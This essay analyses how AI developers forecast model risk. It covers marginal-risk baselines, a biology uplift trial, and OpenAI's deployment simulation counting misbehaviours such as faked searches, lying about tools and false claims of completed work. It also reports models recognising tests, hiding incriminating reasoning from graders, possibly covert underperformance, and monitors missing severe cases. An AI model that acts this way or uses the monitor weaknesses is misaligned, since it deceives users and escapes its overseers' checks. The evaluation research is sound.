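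Other clauses partly protect against this drift. Developers must allow a wide margin for measurement error and missing information when they compare models. A developer that read this as requiring a new model to score clearly below the reference would stop the drift, but the Code doesn't say how wide the margin should be and also accepts equal scores. Each of the ten models must separately have an acceptable level of risk, normally judged against capability tiers the developer has defined. That would catch a tenth model that crossed into a higher tier, but not one that only came close. Reports must also describe how a model differs from others the developer has put on the market, so an attentive official could notice the 13.5-point difference, but nothing in Appendix 2 requires the developer to add up the steps.

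The drift is harmless if the developer puts, say, the fifth model through a full assessment and then uses it as the new reference, because independent evaluators will have had a chance to examine what has changed since the first model.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

A developer can also compare its model with everything people could already use, including books, search engines and rival products. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a framework for doing this with open models. An analysis of marginal risk should:

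1. name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources;
2. establish how much of the harm already happens without open models;
3. describe the existing defences;
4. give evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences;
5. consider how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using the models themselves;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Defences matter because they can cancel out a new ability or be unable to handle the extra volume. An open model that writes fraudulent emails adds little risk if spam filters catch the emails whoever wrote them. AI-generated images of child abuse, however, might overwhelm the police who investigate the existing ones. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found no evidence of marginal risk in the four on targeted email fraud, cyberattacks, disinformation and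 biological weapons. They point out that this doesn't make the studies wrong, but that the studies don't, on their own, show that open models increase the risk.

The result depends heavily on the tools in the baseline. Suppose 1,000 determined novices use a new model to attempt some dangerous procedure, and each has a 6% chance of completing it. These figures are invented.

| What the novices would use otherwise | Chance of success | Extra successes because of the new model |
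|---|---|---|
| Books and web searches | 2% | 40 |
| The developer's previous model | 5% | 10 |
| A rival's model with weak safeguards | 6% | 0 |

The developer could truthfully report any of these three results. It should also report the increase in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, means far more additional deaths than a 5% rise from a rare one, such as shark attacks.

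Developers don't agree on a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they variously use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, distinguishes a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available. It found that developers don't consistently state which one they mean.

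An advantage of assessing marginal risk is that it doesn't require calculating the total risk. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose comparing a new AI system directly with the process it would replace, because the correct answers needed to measure either one's errors are often unavailable. If the two disagree on 50 cases out of 10,000, for example, a reviewer can start with those 50.

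### A trial with novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct measurement of marginal risk in biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together model how someone could make a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus used to carry genes.

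Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. With only nine successes, the trial was too small to show whether AI raised or lowered the rate.

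There were signs of a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a combined analysis designed after seeing the results, the researchers estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

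Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27.0% with AI and 12.0% without, which were too high by factors of about 5.2 and 1.8. But the predicted ratio between the groups, 2.25, lies inside the trial's interval. The forecasters underestimated how hard the work is for novices, but the trial doesn't show whether they were also wrong about how much AI helps.

The trial used models that are now old. Participants started with OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series, among others. They got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, in the last week. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and people's skill at using them will both improve. But the trial also favoured the AI, because the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. It was also easier than a real project,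 because the laboratory and its supplies were already there.

The trial's baseline was the internet without AI, so a developer can't use it to show that its new model adds nothing beyond what older models offer. The trial would also be weak evidence that a 2026 model adds nothing beyond what the internet offers.

Some developers had taken precautions because their models might have reached a dangerous level of help with chemical or biological weapons. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) would presume that any model with similar scores on biology tests has reached that level too, unless evidence such as a laboratory trial indicates otherwise. The interval from the trial described above runs up to 2.62, which is too wide to overturn the presumption. METR's draft uses similar scores as a reason for more caution, while Appendix 2 of the Code uses them as part of a case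 for fewer checks. Scores are better suited to METR's purpose, because a mistaken match there leads to unnecessary precautions, whereas under Appendix 2 it can leave a dangerous model without an independent evaluation.

### Each release raises the baseline for the next

If a developer compares its model with the best ones already available, every release makes the next one look safer. Suppose each new model raises the risk of some attack by 10% over the one before. After ten releases the risk is 2.6 times what it was, though no developer has reported an increase of more than 10%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario.

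One argument for releasing a model is that the decision should depend on what it changes. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding the model prevents no crimes and deprives everyone else of its benefits. This is a good argument when the alternative really is equivalent and will stay available. But *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a company can quickly withdraw a closed model, while nobody can effectively withdraw open weights. A developer that releases open weights because a closed rival offers the same ability may be making that ability permanently available, even if the rival later withdraws its model. People can also alter open weights, so the comparison should count the help the model could give once someone has removed its safeguards.

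The argument also weakens when several companies use it at once. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if each company includes its rivals' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

The *International AI Safety Report* recommends first setting a stable limit on tolerable risk and then judging marginal risk against it. In the invented table, the 6% risk would exceed a limit of 5%, even though the new model added nothing to the risk from the rival's. But knowing this wouldn't settle what the developer should do, because withholding its model would leave novices with the rival's and the risk at 6%. Only the rival, or a regulator with power over both companies, could lower it. A developer should therefore report both the increase over a fixed baseline without AI, which shows how far the total risk has risen, and the increase over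 today's tools, which shows what its own decision changes.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that some companies' safety frameworks allow them to weaken safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. GovAI considers it generally sensible to assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, and considers this easier to measure than total risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's framework, under which the company considers how much a model adds to "currently available tools and information", including open-weight models. The paper criticises this approach because it makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies accept.

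The European Code mostly excludes competitors' models from the comparison, because a developer rarely knows enough about a closed model to use it as a reference. It makes an exception for security, where a developer need not follow the Code's measures against theft if its model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is reasonable because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but it covers more models each time someone releases a more capable open-weight model.

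### Predicting test scores from older models

Comparators can also help to predict how a new model will score on tests that nobody has run yet. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected the published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the possible combinations had a score, but the scores followed a simple pattern. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others, and much of the remaining variation reflects whether a model is stronger in some subjects than in others. Their method estimates each score as

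estimated score = overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The offsets reflect how strong the model is and how easy the benchmark is. The two u values describe the model's particular strengths, and the two v values describe how much the benchmark score depends on them. For a percentage score s, the sum is on a stretched scale, log(s/(100 − s)), because a gain from 95 to 98 usually means more than one from 50 to 53. Older models' scores provide most of the information about the benchmarks, so a few known scores are enough to estimate a new model's offset and u values.

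To test this, the researchers predicted the scores of 27 models, using only models released before each one. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. This improvement is partly an artefact, because the calculation counts the known scores as predictions with no error. If a model has 25 published scores and ten are known, two fifths of its "predictions" are perfect by definition. The method also does worse when no earlier model has a similar profile, which is when a forecaster would most want help.

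Even so, the method gives an outsider a baseline forecast with little effort. If a developer announces a score 20 points above the prediction, a reviewer can ask whether the model has a new ability or was trained on the test questions. The predictions can't replace real scores under Appendix 2, which requires the developer to have run the benchmarks. An error of 4.8 points is also larger than three of the 1.5-point steps in the chain of ten models combined, so the predictions could miss a difference of that size.

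Most of the scores in the collection measure ability in areas such as mathematics, coding, tool use and general knowledge. Predicting harm also requires knowing how many people will attempt an attack, what permissions they will give the model and which safeguards will be running. A forecast based only on the scores would be the same for the chat model and the agent that deletes records. Ability measured by benchmarks can also fail to carry over to real work. Hong and colleagues chose models that did well on biology benchmarks, but those models did not clearly increase the number of novices who finished the core tasks.

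## Predicting a new model's behaviour from its predecessor's conversations

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to harm in real use, partly because they don't account for what people will ask a model to do. A developer that has recorded requests to its old model can give the new one the same requests before release and count how often it misbehaves. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation, and they used it to forecast that GPT-5.4 would fake 1.7 searches in every 100,000 replies.

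### How the simulation works

Suppose a ChatGPT user asks GPT-5.2 to plan a dinner for nine people, and then asks what each guest will owe if the bill comes to $412. A simulation of GPT-5.4 would use that conversation as follows:

1. **Sample.** The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, after software has removed identifying details. It keeps the conversation up to the chosen message and deletes everything after it, including GPT-5.2's answer about the bill.
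2. **Replay.** GPT-5.4 answers the question about the bill instead, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. **Search for new failures.** An automated audit looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Count known failures.** For each listed kind, the grader labels every new reply. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. **Check.** After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compares the two rates.

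If GPT-5.4 used its web browser to divide 412 by nine and acted as though it had searched for the answer, the grader would count one case of "calculator hacking", the team's name for fake searching.

In the paper's notation, X is the new model, Y is the old one, and D_Y is the distribution of conversation openings sampled from Y's users. X → Y means that X answers openings from Y's conversations. For a category of misbehaviour c, the forecast is

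r_c(X → Y) = the share of X's replies to openings from D_Y that the grader flags for c

and the team uses it as an estimate of r_c(X), the share flagged once X is in real use. The estimate is good if people bring similar conversations to both models, and if X behaves in the simulation as it does in the product.

The simulation covers one reply at a time, so it doesn't show how the user would have responded to GPT-5.4's answer, or what the model would have done next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement.

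### What the team fixed in advance

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The graders looked for 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment. Most of the other nine were ways of misleading the user, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 had no predecessor in the study, so the 60 forecasts covered only the three later releases, one for each category per release.

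Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The team registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It registered the final set, which came from a more realistic simulation, on 20 April, the day before it began to look at the outcomes. The categories, measurement period, hypotheses and statistical tests stayed the same. Nobody could have tuned the April forecasts to the outcomes, but GPT-5.4 had been in public use for weeks, and the team might have learned about its behaviour in other ways. In its shorter account of the work, the company calls the GPT-5.4 predictions "pre-registered" and doesn't mention the update.

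Only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release. On the team's own tests, those forecasts did not clearly beat either of the two simpler methods the team had chosen for comparison.

### Did it predict which problems would get worse?

One of those simpler methods used OpenAI's hard test prompts, which come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved and cover nine of the 20 categories. The team checked how often each method correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common, counting only cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In those nine categories, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

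Three of the hard prompts' six wrong predictions concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, and the team counted that as wrong each time. Failing to detect a change is a weakness, but it differs from predicting the wrong change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the hard prompts 7. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9, so neither did much better than chance.

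The team also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any method that separates the common kinds from the rare ones will score well. On the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. Both methods have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

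### The baseline it failed to beat

Repeating the last model's rate was the other method chosen for comparison, and the team's main hypothesis was that the simulation would do better. The data did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. These are some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate | Which came closer |
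|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Simulation |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Last model's rate |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | Last model's rate |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Last model's rate |

The result depends on how the team scored the forecasts. Its test used the negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable a forecast makes the outcome that actually occurred. If q is the actual rate and p the forecast, the score per reply is

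−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

and lower is better. When the rates are small, the simulation's score minus the baseline's is close to q ln(b/p) + p − b, where b is the last model's rate. For calculator hacking, in units of one per 100,000, that gives 35.2 × ln(11.0/1.7) + 1.7 − 11.0, or about 56 points against the simulation. For self-harm, which is much rarer, the difference is about a tenth of a point.

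The result therefore depends mostly on the common kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation lost about 100 points on inventing facts and 57 on calculator hacking, but gained 97 on lying about tools. It lost a net 5 points across the other 17 categories combined. The p-value comes from randomly reversing which method won each category. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about 66% of the time. This is not evidence that the simulation is better, nor that the two are equally accurate, since a different outcome in one common category could have changed which method did better on average.

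Correcting one number did reverse the result. The registered figure for how often GPT-5.2 invented facts was 74 per 100,000, a copying error for 267.7. The wrong figure made the baseline look poor, and the simulation beat it on average. The team found and corrected the error after inspecting the outcomes, and the simulation then lost. The team also corrected a mistake that had weakened the forecasts from hard prompts. The p-value for the simulation's advantage over those forecasts rose from 0.006 to 0.047, and the team says that readers should not treat the corrected result as confirmatory. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% and the 54% but omits the comparison that the simulation lost.

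### What the predecessor is good for

Where rates changed little between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the old rate usually predicted the new one better than the simulation did. It was more accurate in six of the nine categories where the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, while the simulation was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories that changed more. The team suggests that the simulation has a fixed bias, which matters most where little else has changed.

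The eight wins out of 11 are less useful to a forecaster than they look, because before release a forecaster knows only which categories the simulation predicts will change, not which ones will. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted a rate at least 1.5 times higher or lower than GPT-5.2's actual rate in eight categories. Its prediction was closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate than GPT-5.2's rate was in only four of those eight.

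Some of those false alarms come from comparing a simulated rate with a real one. The simulation missed about a third of GPT-5.2's harassment, giving a rate of 37.6 per 100,000 when the actual rate was 56.0. The new model's forecast rate of 36.5 therefore looks like a large improvement when compared with GPT-5.2's actual rate, but almost no change when compared with its simulated rate. For this reason, the team compared two simulated rates when it forecast the direction of a change.

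A forecaster can correct the rates in the same way, much as transport planners correct a budget by past overruns:

corrected forecast = simulated rate for X × (actual rate for Y ÷ simulated rate for Y)

For harassment, the corrected forecast is 36.5 × 56.0/37.6 = 54.4, against an actual rate of 63.4. Over the nine categories for which the paper gives all the figures, the median factor error is 1.25 with the correction, 1.35 for repeating GPT-5.2's rate and 1.49 for the uncorrected simulation. The paper doesn't test this correction, and nine categories from one release, chosen after the outcomes were known, aren't enough to show that it works in general. These results do suggest that combining the old model's rates with its conversations gives better forecasts than using either alone.

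### Why the forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low

A forecast can be wrong because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation. To separate these, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on openings from its own real conversations, once they were available. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)]

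The first bracket compares simulated and real replies to GPT-5.4's own conversations, so it isolates the error from the simulated environment. The second keeps the environment fixed, so it isolates the effect of using the old model's conversations.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The team suspects the main cause was generating replies with different software from that used to serve real users, a problem it says it has since fixed. This is plausible for calculator hacking, which involves misusing a browser, because small differences in how the browser works could change how often the model uses it.

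The two errors can also cancel, so a correct forecast may be partly luck. A developer can't run GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's conversations before they exist, but it can run GPT-5.2 on GPT-5.2's conversations, compare the result with GPT-5.2's real record, and distrust the forecast in any category where the two differ.

Developers might reduce the remaining error, which comes from the conversations, by using only the most recent ones. The team sampled from the whole period of the old model's use, but found that in a typical category the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. OpenAI also changed its standing instructions to the models during those periods, so shifts in what people asked may explain only part of the variation.

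The team also used calculator hacking to test whether a simulation can reveal a new failure. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit of a simulation of that release would have found it beforehand. But this was a single case, the team already knew about the behaviour when it ran the audit, and OpenAI says it was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The team concludes that none occurred at a rate above about 3 per 100,000, assuming the audit never misses a behaviour with at least ten cases in the sample.

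### Whether the model can tell that it is in a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, so a forecast based on that test may underestimate misbehaviour. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Replaying the predecessor's conversations should help because they took place with real users.

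To measure the effect, the OpenAI team had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. It judged at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of conventional tests to be tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 also reasoned about how it was being overseen or graded in 62% to 76% of samples from conventional alignment tests, against 0.12% of samples from real conversations.

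These results come from GPT-5.2 replaying its own conversations, which is the easiest case. A new model continues a conversation in which a different model wrote every earlier reply, and it might notice. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are somewhat reassuring, because the grader flagged reasoning that mentioned an evaluation in 2.7 replies per 100,000, compared with 2.2 in real use. However, the model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and these counts would miss that.

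### Replaying the work of coding agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because an agent edits files, runs commands and contacts other services. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. The team therefore had another model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' responses.

To make them realistic, the team gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. The team tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, with GPT-5.5 as the new model. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with all of them,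 compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

A judge can be fooled because the simulation is good or because the judge is weak. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the simulated version fooled the judge, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, 42% of the time. Comparing the simulated and real rates of misbehaviour is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, the rates were similar to the real ones, though OpenAI describes them as only "just about" within the error bars.

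Forecasts for agents have rarely been tested against outcomes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) predicted slightly more misbehaviour than with GPT-5.4, nearly all of it minor. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and OpenAI saw increases "of similar magnitude" when it monitored its staff's use of the model. This match is encouraging, but some of the replayed sessions came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast did not rest only on sessions from its predecessor.

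### What an outsider can do with public conversations

Outsiders without access to ChatGPT's private conversations can replay public ones. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The OpenAI team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

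The average factor error was 2.44, against 1.75 with recent private conversations. When the team used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, it was right 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This is better than one might expect, given that the conversations were two to three years old and two thirds of those sampled had no more than two user messages.

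The predictions are still too imprecise for many decisions. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If WildChat gave a rate of 10 per 100,000, the real rate could easily be 3 or 30, and occasionally 100. The errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents, which include lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Few people used chatbots as agents in 2023, so the WildChat conversations contain little that would provoke such behaviour. They did still reveal calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real one.

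Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, although the graders use it to judge whether the model meant to mislead. Without it, the average error for misleading behaviour in the original study rose from 2.5 to 3.1, which was not statistically significant, but it became much harder to judge whether a model had concealed its uncertainty.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for auditing alignment, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. The researchers don't know whether this is because ordinary chats provide evidence about dangerous behaviour or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary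 faults. They also acknowledge that GPT-5.4, as the judge, may favour other OpenAI models.

Outsiders still need the developer to give them early access if they want to forecast a model's behaviour before release rather than describe it afterwards. The size of the errors in predictions from WildChat is known only because OpenAI compared those predictions with private data. No other developer appears to have published such a comparison, so the factor of 2.44 may not apply to other companies' models.

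### When the record stops being a guide

Forecasters who replay old conversations assume that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. If OpenAI gave a new model permission to send email from users' accounts, earlier conversations would not show what people would ask it to send, however many were sampled. World events, seasons and new products also change what people ask. The forecasts described here covered four similar models over eight months, and Williams and colleagues warn against taking them as evidence that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can act on. The method also cannot measure harms too rare to appear in the sample, which OpenAI says are those occurring in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages.

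The ChatGPT forecasts left out some traffic, such as conversations from corporate accounts, that may well include more long, high-stakes work. The forecasts for coding agents cover OpenAI's own staff, whose habits probably differ from customers'.

Comparing the forecast with the outcome can't reveal the grader's mistakes, because a grader that misses half the cases both before and after release will make the forecast look perfect. OpenAI tested its monitor for coding agents on 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as severe, and it caught 97.6% of them over repeated runs. The company then removed each known category from the monitor's instructions to imitate misbehaviour that nobody had anticipated. The monitor still detected something wrong in 95% of severe cases, but rated fewer than half of them as severe, and human reviewers mainly looked at cases with that rating.

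Several graders also depend on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. A grader that worked well on the predecessor could therefore undercount the same misbehaviour in its successor, and the forecast would show an improvement that had not happened. Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that it would probably not catch the model covertly underperforming in tests.

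### Later forecasts and who checks them

OpenAI has kept using the method but has not yet built up a series of forecasts checked against what happened. The GPT-5.5 forecasts of April 2026 came with a warning that the method was "still experimental" and sometimes had significant biases. They also left out the company's other safeguards, so OpenAI expected the real rates to be lower. By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the actual results.

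Such a change can have a large effect on the published estimates. The estimate for harassment was 56 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the new method, it found no significant difference in harassment between them, so most of the apparent sixfold improvement probably came from the change in measurement.

The July forecasts were more cautious in one respect, because they compared simulated rates with other simulated rates. They predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content than with GPT-5.5 and about 30% fewer false claims to have completed work. The company also published a check on the simulation, in which replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations gave a median factor error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But the company counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large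 up to 10% of the time, and it did not adjust for testing many categories. Twenty such tests could produce about two false alarms even if nothing had changed.

No independent replication seems to have appeared, and OpenAI designed the simulation, supplied the graders and chose the baselines. Its researchers deserve credit for publishing corrections that weakened their own results, but an outsider could not have found the copying error that made the simulation look better than the baseline. An auditor with access to the frozen forecasts, the graders and a random sample of conversations could have checked that comparison. OpenAI could also have kept a copy of the April method and run it alongside the new one on GPT-5.5's real traffic, so that the earlier forecasts were still tested after it improved the simulation.

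## Estimating harms too rare to appear in tests

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that deployment simulation becomes less precise as failures become rarer. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million, but a model that handles a billion conversations would produce it about 100 times.

### The rule of three

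Suppose a developer replays n independent conversations and finds no case of some serious failure. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, we can set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The rule relies on ln(1 − p) being very close to −p when p is small. One million conversations without a failure give a bound of about 3 per million, which still allows up to about 3,000 failures in a billion conversations.

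The bound is only an upper limit, and the test result is consistent with a true number of 3,000, 30 or none. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion conversations, the developer would need three billion conversations without a failure. A result of no failures is only a little stronger than a result of one, since a single failure would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The rule assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If the million replays consist of 10,000 conversations replayed 100 times each, a failure that depends on what the user asked had only 10,000 chances to appear, and the bound for it is closer to 3 per 10,000.

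### Test miles for driverless cars

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, asked whether test-driving could show that driverless cars are safe. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A developer would need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars do no worse, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the study. The rule of three gives this figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take more than 12 years to drive that far.

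The required test distance depends on what counts as a failure. Driverless Future, a commentary site, counts fatal crashes instead of deaths and gets 291 million miles. Fatal crashes are the better unit for this calculation because one crash can kill several people, so deaths aren't independent. Accepting 50% confidence would reduce the distance to 67 million miles.

Another objection is that people don't judge a car's safety by its mileage alone. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list about system safety, argues that driving tests should be judged by how much they add to the confidence people already had from the precautions taken in development. The same applies to an AI model. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a flaw that causes one failure per million conversations, and an 80% chance that it doesn't. A flawed model would have a 37% chance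 of getting through a million conversations without a failure, so after a clean test the reviewer should lower the 20% to about 8%. Most of the reviewer's confidence still comes from whatever justified the original 80%.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has nearly reached Kalra and Paddock's mileage figure. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 estimated for human drivers. They had about 3 crashes involving a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected with human drivers.

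These differences are far too large to be due to chance. The crash counts come from reports that federal regulators require, and Waymo publishes the data needed to repeat the analysis. The comparison may be slightly biased against Waymo, because human drivers report a smaller share of their crashes and Waymo corrects for this only in the figure for all injuries.

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so even a single death involving a Waymo car would leave the comparison inconclusive. The results also cover only surface streets, in cities without much snow. The human average includes people who were drunk or distracted, so we can't use it to judge how Waymo's cars compare with a sober, attentive driver.

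Waymo also pools the miles driven by all its software releases, because dividing them would make the results less certain. The 82% therefore describes the fleet's past performance across releases, and the latest release could be better or worse. Waymo called the data "unequivocal" in a public statement in September 2026, but it uses a separate safety review, rather than this comparison, to decide whether new software is safe enough to release. An AI developer would have a harder time justifying pooling its models this way, since a new model can differ from the last one in what it can do as well as in how reliably it does it.

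### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

The rule of three uses only the fact that no failure occurred, so it ignores how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, gets more information from the same queries. It estimates each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query would produce the bad output, even if it didn't in the test. The model may refuse two queries in the test, but if it would comply with one of them once in a thousand attempts and with the other once in a billion, the first is much more worrying.

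Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The method looks at how quickly those highest values rise as the number of queries grows, and assumes that they will keep rising in the same way. It first converts each probability to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

It then fits a straight line to the top of the distribution:

ln(1/n) = a × Q_ψ(n) + b

and converts the result back to a probability:

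Q_p(n) = exp(−exp(−Q_ψ(n)))

The symbols mean:

- p is the elicitation probability of a query, and ψ is its score, which rises with p;
- n is the number of queries in deployment;
- Q_ψ(n) is the score that only one query in n reaches, and Q_p(n) is the corresponding probability, which serves as the forecast for the worst of n queries;
- a and b are the slope and intercept of the line, which the researchers fit by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test.

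Solving the second equation gives Q_ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a. The paper has ln n − b instead of ln n + b, apparently a sign error.

The line means that each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the exponent of the highest probability (ignoring the minus sign) shrinks by the same proportion. As an invented example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁸ of producing the bad output, and the single worst has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, or by a quarter. It should shrink by another quarter to 4.5 for 10,000 queries, and to about 3.4 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the bad output about once in 2,400 attempts, compared with once in a million for the worst test query.

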